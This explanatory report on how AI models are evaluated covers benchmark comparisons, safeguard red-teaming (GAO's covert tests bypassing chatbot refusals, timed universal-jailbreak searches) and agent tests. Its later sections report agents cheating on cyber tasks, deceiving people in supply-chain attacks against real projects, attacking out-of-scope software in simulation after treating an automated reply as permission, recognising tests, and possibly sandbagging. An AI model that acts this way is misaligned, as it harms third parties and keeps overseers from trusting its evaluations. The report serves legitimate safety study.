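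The Kimi K3 result rests on the least evidence. The British and American institutes had only a few days with Moonshot's new model before they published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026. Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes only from ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code inside Chrome. For each flaw, a model gets credit for each step it completes, out of 16, towards a working attack. Kimi K3 earned 32 per cent of the credit and GLM-5.2 24 per cent.

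The institutes stated these limits clearly and gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error than the other models. But a statistical margin covers only chance variation in which tasks of this kind were selected, not the possibility that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at browser flaws compared with, say, breaking weak encryption. The centre's two scores for GLM-5.2 on this benchmark also differ by an unexplained 3 points. Its report two weeks earlier gave 21 per cent, with a standard error of about 1 point. The difference would not alter the ranking, but it suggests that changes in set-up can matter more than the published margins imply.

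Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious step, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The best American models reached it for 20 on average. Kimi K3's true success rate on similar flaws could still be as high as about 7 per cent, but it is very unlikely to be near 50 per cent. Kimi K3 also got less far than the American models in a simulated attack on a company network. The score is based only on ExploitBench, but the simulated attack also supports the ranking.

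In the July comparisons, the centre ran the American models without their outer safeguards, such as filters. Members of the public get GPT-5.5 with filters, and may find it less helpful for cyber work than a Chinese model with a lower score.

### Cost and censorship

In September 2025 the centre found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher across the seven. The centre would have had little reason to publish the later result if it only wanted to make American models look good.

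The comparison covers a single American model because of how the centre chose it. CAISI removed every American model that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini was left. It is reasonable to compare models of similar ability. Filtering on the price per token is harder to defend, because an expensive model that needs few tokens can be cheaper for the whole job. The list prices show how much depends on the work:

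| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input, from a cache | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

If both models use 10,000 tokens of new input, 100,000 of repeated input and 20,000 of output on a task, V4 Pro costs about 8.8 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 10.5 cents. If they summarise a long document, with 50,000 tokens of new input and 5,000 of output, V4 Pro costs 10.4 cents and GPT-5.4 mini 6 cents. In practice the models also use different numbers of tokens for the same task, and the centre's measurements take this into account.

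When comparing costs, CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved. This keeps a model from looking cheap because it stops early on tasks it fails, but customers pay for failed attempts too. If each attempt costs 10 cents and half of them succeed, each success costs 20 cents on average.

The censorship comparison measures agreement with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Testers ask a model politically sensitive questions in several languages and check its answers against a list of the party's talking points. The "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of those points that the answers support. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and close to zero in Spanish and Arabic, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the agreement found in Chinese.

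The party has a known position on the test questions, and most users rarely ask them, so a score of 26 per cent does not mean that a quarter of the model's answers in ordinary use are propaganda. The score also covers only one government's views, so it can't show whether a model favours anybody else's. The centre added questions and talking points between the DeepSeek and Kimi reports and warned that their scores are not directly comparable. The GLM-5.2 report has no censorship results.

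### Public leaderboards

Companies and research groups publish their own rankings, usually faster and for more models than governments do. These rankings can give very different impressions of the gap between American and Chinese models. In October 2026, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis based on LiveBench, a public leaderboard on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one 47, a gap of 28 per cent.

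New releases in the weeks between and a change in how Artificial Analysis calculates its index explain some of this. But percentage gaps are a bad measure because they shrink when a test is easy. In the centre's own table, V4 Pro is 3 per cent behind GPT-5.5 on OTIS-AIME-2025 and 44 per cent behind it on PortBench in the same month.

Rankings can also go out of date within months. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Kimi K3 was third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by September. The newspaper attributed the fall to newer models from other companies. The index covers general ability, so Kimi K3's third place in July is consistent with its poor result at writing cyberattacks the same month.

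*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the closest public counterpart to the centre's scale. Its method also puts models and tests on one scale, but it needs only the total score on each benchmark, while item response theory needs the result on every task. Researchers can therefore combine many more benchmarks and go back further in time, but they can't see which tasks a model failed, and they depend on scores that different people produced in different ways. Tom's Hardware reported that the research group Epoch AI, which also tracks the gap, put Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5. This is close to the centre's figures of six months for GLM-5.2 and eight for V4 Pro, and the agreement between separate groups is better evidence than either group's figures alone.

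### NIST's platform for outside data

In July 2026, another part of NIST opened a different kind of benchmark service, the AI Technology Evaluation, for two groups of volunteers (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can get, along with a task to perform on it, and learn how well leading models perform it. Model providers submit their models and learn how they compare with others, without seeing the data. A fire service could, in principle, supply its own flood footage and find out which models can tell a passable road from a flooded one.

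NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* lists three opening tasks, all in image analysis: quantum dots (tiny structures used in physics research), genomics data and events in video. These tasks are much closer to specific jobs than a mathematics olympiad is, so a good result should transfer better to those jobs and worse to anything else.

The platform started with three tests and results from one model, according to the road map that NIST (2026) published with it, so there is little to compare so far. NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks, with a public leaderboard that gives each model's name, scores and uncertainty. The dates depend on capacity and participation. Participation is voluntary, so a developer who expects a bad result can stay away, but the centre can download and test any open-weight model without asking.

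### DualChem

In October 2026 the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, gained a private benchmark called DualChem. Its 600 chemistry questions, written by experts and reviewed by people with doctorates, cover knowledge that could be used for good or harm, so wrong answers may be safer than right ones. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, developed the benchmark under a research agreement with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that the government chose the subject.

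Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were generally about 50 per cent accurate, while the best reached roughly 67 per cent. With 600 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The best models are therefore clearly better than typical ones, but a difference of 2 or 3 points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

Scale also compared how dangerous the models and the experts judged each question to be, and found significant differences. Even when a model recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find them. The lack of refusals may be more informative about the models than the accuracy figures are, because a lack of chemical knowledge can't explain it.

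The accuracy figures are ambiguous. A developer could lower its model's score by training it to refuse, by removing chemistry from its training data or by building a worse model, and all three would also make it less useful to honest chemists. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the team wanted to study how much "uplift" a novice could get, or help beyond what the person already knows. But a model's correct answer can be one that the novice could have found in a textbook or can't follow. To measure uplift, researchers have to give the same task to people with and without the model.

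## Adversarial tests of safeguards

A benchmark such as DualChem records how models respond to a fixed list of questions, but a real attacker can try again after a refusal. Red teamers test safeguards in the same way. They ask for help that the system is supposed to withhold, and keep trying until they get it or run out of time. Their results measure how much effort, skill and time it takes to get the prohibited help.

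The result is not the probability that someone will cause harm. For one kind of attack, that depends on at least four things:

successful attacks a year = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × share who then act × share whose attack works.

Red teaming helps to estimate only the second, and only for people with roughly the testers' skill and patience.

### A weakness and a success rate

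A tester who gets the flood chatbot to reveal a resident's address even once has proved that a weakness exists and refuted any claim that the chatbot never reveals addresses. It is more useful to know how hard the weakness was to find, because nearly every system has weaknesses. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes in an explainer on the misuse of generative AI that NIST and others have found that no AI system can be fully secured.

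To report a success rate, testers also have to define the attacker's skill, access, budget and number of attempts. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports both kinds of result from the American centre's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. The centre's experts found two new security flaws and built an attack that worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and posed as the user on websites where the user had logged in. The 50 per cent rate applies to one attack by experts who already knew about the flaws. An ordinary criminal would presumably have been far less likely to find the flaws and build the attack.

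The centre's experts at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but changed their minds after further analysis. If they had stopped earlier, they would have reported a much more reassuring result. Testers who find nothing should therefore say how long they tried. If a team fails after 40 hours, either the task takes a team like theirs more than 40 hours or they were unlucky.

Leaving out failed searches makes a safeguard look weaker than it is. Say that one team gets past it after 5 hours, another after 8, and a third gives up after 40. The two successes took 6.5 hours on average. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, a better estimate is

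total hours ÷ successes = (5 + 8 + 40) ÷ 2 = 26.5 hours.

### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, found that all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes tests that GAO ran at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. GAO used survey and web traffic data to pick four widely used platforms. It randomly assigned two to a scenario in which an explosive device causes mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm, and tested each platform once. Safeguards on all four reacted, for example by refusing requests or removing information, but the investigators bypassed them with common techniques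 and got usable information from each platform in under 12 hours.

GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the plans largely viable, though the plans contained errors. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one proposed date matched no scheduled event and other answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. For safety, the investigators modified some of their checks and did not test every instruction. They assessed whether the information could help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed.

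The 12-hour figure is a rough measure of effort, an upper limit for professional investigators who also drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. GAO says the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. GAO pointed to its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. The objection matters more for judging how much a chatbot helps than for judging whether the safeguards held, because a plan whose hardest part came from an investigator is weak evidence of the chatbot's contribution.

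Anthropic also pointed out that GAO could not measure uplift because it had no comparison group working without a chatbot. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Yet its report, as quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), says that plans which "could have taken weeks or months were instead completed in hours". GAO measured the hours but estimated the weeks or months by judgement. The report also says that the details were not novel and that many are on the internet, so its argument that AI makes attacks easier depends heavily on this estimated saving of time.

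GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons among platforms. A short calculation shows how little four trials can establish. If they were independent attempts on similar targets, the 95 per cent lower bound on the success rate is the value of p for which

p^4 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.47.

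Investigators like these would therefore probably succeed at least about half the time against platforms of this kind. For any one platform, one success in one trial gives a lower bound of only 5 per cent on the success rate.

Even if one platform had resisted its test, the result would not have justified a ranking. If four equally strong platforms each failed 75 per cent of the time, exactly one would resist in 42 per cent of such exercises. Random assignment kept the investigators from choosing which platform got which scenario, but with only one test per platform, they could not have told whether a platform resisted because it was strong or because its scenario made it hard to break.

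Safeguard failures look rare as a share of individual answers. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO's Kevin Walsh described one company's review of more than 300 prompts. A third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and others to safer suggestions. OpenAI, which reviewed 325 responses, said that three had fallen short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, under 1 per cent of the answers failed by OpenAI's own standard. GAO still obtained the help it sought, because an attacker can ignore the refusals and keep the few answers that help.

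SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, said that it moderates accounts differently and that the paid American accounts GAO used have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. The Grok result may not apply to free or foreign accounts. It is still relevant to security, since a malicious person in the United States can presumably buy a subscription.

Some safeguards also take effect after a model has answered. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, though GAO could not tell whether these were safety measures or errors. A suspension can't take information back, but the company might be alerted in time to call the police. GAO did not design its tests to measure how often that would prevent an attack.

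### From minutes to hours

UK AISI has tracked effort more directly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts tested each for a universal jailbreak, a single way past the safeguards that works for nearly all prohibited requests of one type, in this case biological misuse. They needed about 10 minutes to find one in the first model and more than seven hours in the second, roughly a 40-fold increase. The institute had still found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

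This is good evidence that a developer can make one type of misuse much harder within months. It doesn't show that safeguards in general improved 40-fold, because the institute also found that their strength varied between models and types of request. The seven hours also aren't comparable with GAO's 12, because the British experts were looking for a general way past the safeguards, while GAO's investigators were assembling a complete plan.

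Search times also depend heavily on luck. Suppose each figure comes from a single search and the chance of success is constant from one minute to the next. The 95 per cent range for the true ratio between the two average times then runs from the observed ratio divided by 39 to the observed ratio multiplied by 39. For an observed ratio of 42, the range is about 1.1 to 1,600. The second model was probably harder to break, but how much harder is very uncertain unless several teams repeat the search.

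A 40-fold rise in the effort needed to break a safeguard may not cut misuse 40-fold. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people with the testers' skill want a resident's address from the flood chatbot. Of these, 900 give up within ten minutes, another 90 give up within seven hours and 10 carry on for as long as it takes. Making the safeguard take seven hours to break instead of ten minutes would therefore cut the number who get through from 100 to 10, a tenfold fall.

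Even that gain disappears if one of the ten posts the method online, since the others can then copy it in minutes. The protection seven hours provides therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices and blocks a new method. The figure also doesn't apply to open-weight models, whose users can run them without the developer's filters.

### A count of 139 failures

In October 2024 about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company, as part of its ARIA pilot. The targets were Meta's Llama model, a platform called Anote, the avatar generator Synthesia and a security product from Robust Intelligence. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, says the participants found 139 new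 ways to get around the systems' safeguards.

The count works out at about 1.7 findings per person per day, so weaknesses were not hard for these researchers to find. We can't calculate a failure rate from it because nobody has published the number of attempts. The count also depends on how the organisers counted. One trick that worked on three systems could be one finding or three, and a leak of personal data counts the same as a rude reply unless someone grades the findings by severity. Twice as many researchers would probably have produced a higher count from the same systems.

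A count becomes more useful if two teams search separately and compare their lists. A method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations gives

estimated total = first team's findings × second team's findings ÷ findings in common.

Suppose one team had found 80 of the 139 weaknesses and another had found 70, with 11 found by both. The estimated total would be 80 × 70 ÷ 11, or about 509, so most weaknesses would still be undiscovered. If the teams had found 100 and 89, with 50 in common, they would still have found 139 between them, but the estimated total would be only 178. The method assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which makes the estimate too low.

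The participants were also trying out NIST's list of generative AI risks, and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to be useful. Two testers could put the same failure in different categories, which would make any breakdown of the 139 failures by category unreliable. This finding doesn't depend on which models the researchers attacked.

NIST never published the completed report. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that such studies had been very hard to release under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the reason remains unconfirmed. Company representatives attended the exercise and could presumably fix the failures they saw, but outsiders can't check how serious those failures were. In July 2025 the Trump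 administration's AI Action Plan called for the same kind of testing.

### Whether an update makes a result expire

All four developers told GAO that their products had improved since the tests, and Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI said that "every layer of our technology stack has been improved" (Scripps News, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*). Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that GAO tested Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, and companies had released newer models before the report came out. If an update blocks the investigators' methods, the findings no longer describe the current products.

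OpenAI offered the most specific evidence by replaying the requests behind the 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model generally refused more often or gave safer answers, and it refused the requests that had led to the three responses OpenAI considered failures. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified this. More importantly, a replay tests only whether the old attack still works, while a real attacker who met a new refusal would change the next request.

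The other companies gave assurances without comparable results. Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the findings, and said it could not verify them, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WFTV. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. GAO had good reason to keep its prompts from the public, but a developer can't confirm that it has fixed the problem without them.

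A clean result can go out of date even if the system is not updated, because attackers invent new methods. If testers fail to break the flood chatbot in March and somebody publishes a new attack in April, the March result doesn't show whether the chatbot can resist it. A developer who dismisses an old failure because the system has since been updated should also accept that old successes lose their value.

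An update can make findings about particular weaknesses out of date, but it is much less likely to change whether a system can be broken at all. UK AISI's experts found weaknesses in every system they tested, including newer ones with much stronger safeguards, so it would be surprising if an ordinary update removed them all. An update can still change how much effort it takes to break the system. GAO could measure that effort by giving investigators of similar skill the same scenarios and another 12 hours on each new version, first with the old prompts and then with freedom to adapt them. If the old prompts failed but the investigators succeeded again in about the same time, the update would have fixed the reported weaknesses without making the platform much harder to misuse.

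## Simulated environments for AI agents

In GAO's tests the chatbots only produced text, so a person would have had to carry out any plan. An agent can act by itself, sometimes for hours. Suppose the city upgrades its flood chatbot to book buses and send alerts to phones. Testers need to know what it does as well as what it writes. They can't let it send false alarms to real families, so they test it on an imitation of the city's computers.

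### The parts of an agent test

A test of the flood agent would need:

- Environment: copies of the bus booking system, the shelter list and the alert service, with invented residents.
- Goal: for example, to move 300 people from the riverside to open shelters.
- Tools: the accounts and programs that the agent may use.
- Budget: a limit on tokens, time or money.
- Log: a record of every command and result, and usually of the model's written reasoning.
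- Scoring rule: often a script that checks how things ended, such as whether the buses reached open shelters.

In a capability run, testers give the agent a goal and see whether it can reach it. In a propensity run, they give it an ordinary task and see whether it does something nobody asked for. For example, the flood agent might run short of buses and take over the school district's fleet without permission. It would pass a capability run because everyone reaches a shelter, but in a propensity run the same log would be evidence of a serious fault. A script will detect the unauthorised use of the buses only if its author anticipated it, so testers who study propensity have to search the whole log.

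National programmes should search the logs of capability runs for cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model UK AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes in its cybersecurity tests. The institute counts an action as cheating if it serves the task's goal but is out of scope or explicitly prohibited. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of tests. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks but cheats on 12 of those, it has solved only 38 without cheating, although it might have been able to solve some of the 12 properly.

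UK AISI's software for running such tests is Inspect, which it released as open source in April 2024. According to AISI, Inspect includes tools for writing prompts, giving models access to other programs, holding long exchanges and having a model grade the results. AISI later added a program for analysing logs and a toolkit for sandboxes, which are sealed-off computers that keep an agent's commands from reaching other systems. Because the software is shared, another institute can rerun a test with the same tools, budget and scoring rule. But Inspect can't make a simulated network realistic, and a fault in its code may give everyone who uses it the same wrong answer.

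### A 32-step attack on a company network

An agent may pass separate tests of each skill that an attack requires and still fail to combine them. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated company network that tests the whole sequence. The agent has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do this. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

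In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. If p is the share of n attempts that succeeded, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the two ends of the range are

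(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

| Model | Finished | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

Three successes show that Mythos Preview can complete this attack without human help, but they are too few to establish how often it would, or to rank it against GPT-5.5. Even the increase from three to six could be luck. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and 9 of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would have at least six of the nine successes about 18 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5's score has also changed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the institute's earlier result as 2 of 10.

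The average number of steps makes better use of ten attempts, because a failed attempt also counts for something. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average in April, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Three of Mythos Preview's attempts reached step 32, so the seven failures must have averaged

(10 × 22 − 3 × 32) ÷ 7 ≈ 18 steps.

The agent therefore tended to fail after the halfway point. In a long chain, a small gain in per-step reliability makes the agent much more likely to finish. If every step were equally hard and the agent had one try at each, it would need a 96.3 per cent chance of success at each step to finish 30 per cent of its attempts, and a 98.4 per cent chance to finish 60 per cent.

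The token limit also affects the result. Models were still making progress when they reached 100 million tokens, so the institute expects they would do better with more. It sees the same effect in its shorter cyber tasks, where it allows only 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and without it the model also solved the sixth every time.

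UK AISI reports that the simulated network has no active defenders and little of the defensive software that companies often have, and that an agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The agent also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that these runs do not show whether it could attack a well-defended one.

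Failures need to be interpreted with the same care. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish the institute's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which was built to test models on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached that equipment, so its failure was poor evidence of how it would handle it. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

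### Zero Energy

UK AISI planted a route to the target in The Last Ones. A skilled puzzle-solver may find such a route because it was designed to be found. Real companies do not leave one on purpose. For its next large test, the institute therefore built a network with stronger security and no planted route, after consulting the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency.

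UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated equipment fault.

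These results are much less uncertain than three in ten. The Wilson interval is 76 to 100 per cent for 12 of 12 and 74 to 100 per cent for 11 of 11. If the interrupted run had failed, GPT-6 Astra's lower bound would fall to 65 per cent, still far above any rate GPT-5.6 Sol's record suggests.

To succeed, a model had to hand over a particular administrator credential, and the institute gave it the goal without any hints, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* on the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro. Success on this test is hard to dispute or fake. But testers can't easily give partial credit when nobody knows the steps in advance, so a model that came close may score zero.

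A mistake in the set-up made the test easier by giving the models more access to internal systems than the researchers had intended, though no login credentials. The runs therefore show what the two Astra models can do from inside a network, but provide little evidence about whether they could have got in. The institute plans to test both starting points in the next version.

The simulated network had automated defences but no security staff watching it. The NCSC's Peter Haigh, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

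Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168. The institute that built the test network had spent five months on it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Testers who take five months to build each new network may struggle to keep up with new models.

### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

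UK AISI's clearest evidence about propensity first came from a capability test. In July 2026 it ran seven models on two simulated networks and gave the agents access to the real internet so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, the filters that block help with hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team found on 28 July, after an alarm about data leaving a test machine, that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

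| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent deceived people while trying to get malicious code into a public software project. This is a *supply-chain attack*, because the harm would spread to everyone who later installed the software. A human reviewer rejected the code. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm and has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that several attempts came close to succeeding.

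The share of runs is a better measure than the count of 19 actions, most of which came from one agent's sustained effort. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and materials for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. One bad run could therefore lead to several more, so the 21 per cent is much less certain than it would be if the 43 runs had been independent.

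The lack of incidents among the other five models is also weak evidence, because they averaged about nine runs each. A model with no incidents in nine runs could still act this way up to 30 per cent of the time.

The test was partly at fault. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people. However, some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

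The institute has since decided that testers must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that an agent can solve each task by the intended route.

### Unrequested attacks in full simulation

In September UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour in an environment simulated entirely by other language models, so none of the agent's actions reached a real system (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The institute asked the agent only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, again with the cyber classifiers switched off.

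Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that Astra carried out a complete attack on out-of-scope software projects in 29.2 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent. GPT-5.5 never did, but it was run on a smaller set of tests.

The institute drew on past incidents to decide what to test, so Astra's attack rate of 29.2 per cent does not predict how often it would attack somebody in ordinary use. More routine tasks would have produced a lower rate from the same model. The comparison between models is more useful, provided that they faced the same scenarios. If they did, Astra was between four and five times as likely as Sol to attack.

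The models might rank differently in another setting. OpenAI reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned or destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office environments. Both findings can be true, so a city that wants to know whether its flood agent will send alerts without permission should test it on alerts rather than rely on a general ranking of models' behaviour.

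The wording of the instructions made a large difference. The institute took the 10 scenarios most likely to trigger the behaviour and stated more plainly that anything not on the list was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52 per cent) to 4 of 49 (8 per cent).

Some of that fall could be due to chance. If the institute used the same 50 runs to pick the worst scenarios, it will have included some that looked bad only by chance, and these would look better in a repeat. But even if the ten were really no worse than the rest, their rate should have fallen only to the overall 29 per cent. It fell to 8 per cent, so the clearer rule almost certainly helped.

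A buyer can easily remove most of the problem by adding one plain sentence about scope. But an agent that ignores a plain rule in one run out of twelve is still not safe to run unsupervised on other people's systems.

Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked. An automated reply always told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that no human had written the reply. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that the two older models never asked. A user who answered "no" might have stopped some attacks, which the institute could test by giving that answer in half the runs. The result would matter far more to an office where someone reads the agent's messages than to one where the agent works alone overnight.

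### Whether the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. UK AISI calls it the main limitation of the Astra results, because a model may behave differently if it recognises the simulation.

The bias can go either way. A model may behave better because it has learned that testers penalise bad behaviour, as a driver slows down near a speed camera. Or it may behave worse because it takes the exercise for a game in which nobody can get hurt. The measured rate mixes the two kinds of run:

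measured rate = share of runs where it suspects a test × attack rate in those runs + share of other runs × attack rate in those.

Suppose that Astra suspected a test in 60 per cent of its runs. These two invented cases both produce the published figure:

| | Attack rate when it suspects a test | Attack rate when it doesn't | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It thinks the test is a game | 40% | 13% | 29.2% |
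| It behaves better in a test | 10% | 58% | 29.2% |

The rate in runs where the model detects no sign of a test is the better guide to its behaviour on a real network. That rate could be less than half the measured rate or about twice it. Awareness of testing can also distort comparisons between models. If Astra is better than Sol at detecting simulations, this may account for some of the gap between 29.2 and 6.3 per cent.

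To judge how serious the problem is, the institute reviewed the logs and compared the behaviour with earlier incidents on real systems. It concluded that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The evidence supports this modest claim. In the July runs, some models did this with a live connection, but those were other models, and the institute could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. Anthropic found the reverse problem in four incidents during its own testing. It had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet.

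Testers can search a log for places where the model writes that something looks fake. This gives only a minimum estimate of how often the model recognises a test, since it may do so without writing it down. OpenAI's results for Astra likewise led the company to call for auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's written reasoning.

Hiding a test from an agent is hard. UK AISI reports that in April 2026 its engineers placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can work out this much from its surroundings could presumably work out that it is being tested.

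A fairly easy check would be to tell the model in half the runs that everything is simulated and say nothing in the other half. If the attack rate is much higher in the runs where the model is told, the measured rate probably overstates the danger on a real network. If it is lower in those runs, the measured rate is probably too low. If there is no difference, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have detected the simulation in every run, or its behaviour may not depend on whether the environment is real. Testers could narrow this down by making the simulation more realistic in stages and checking whether the rate changes.

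Capability runs have a similar weakness. A model that recognises a test of dangerous skills could deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*, and testers would then underestimate its abilities. Sandbagging could explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, but not the 23 successes in Zero Energy, because a model can't fake a working attack.

### Joint tests by national institutes

Several governments' institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members also test agents together. In July 2025 UK AISI published an account of a joint agent-testing exercise, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. A year later the network met in Seoul and was still working out best practice for evaluations.

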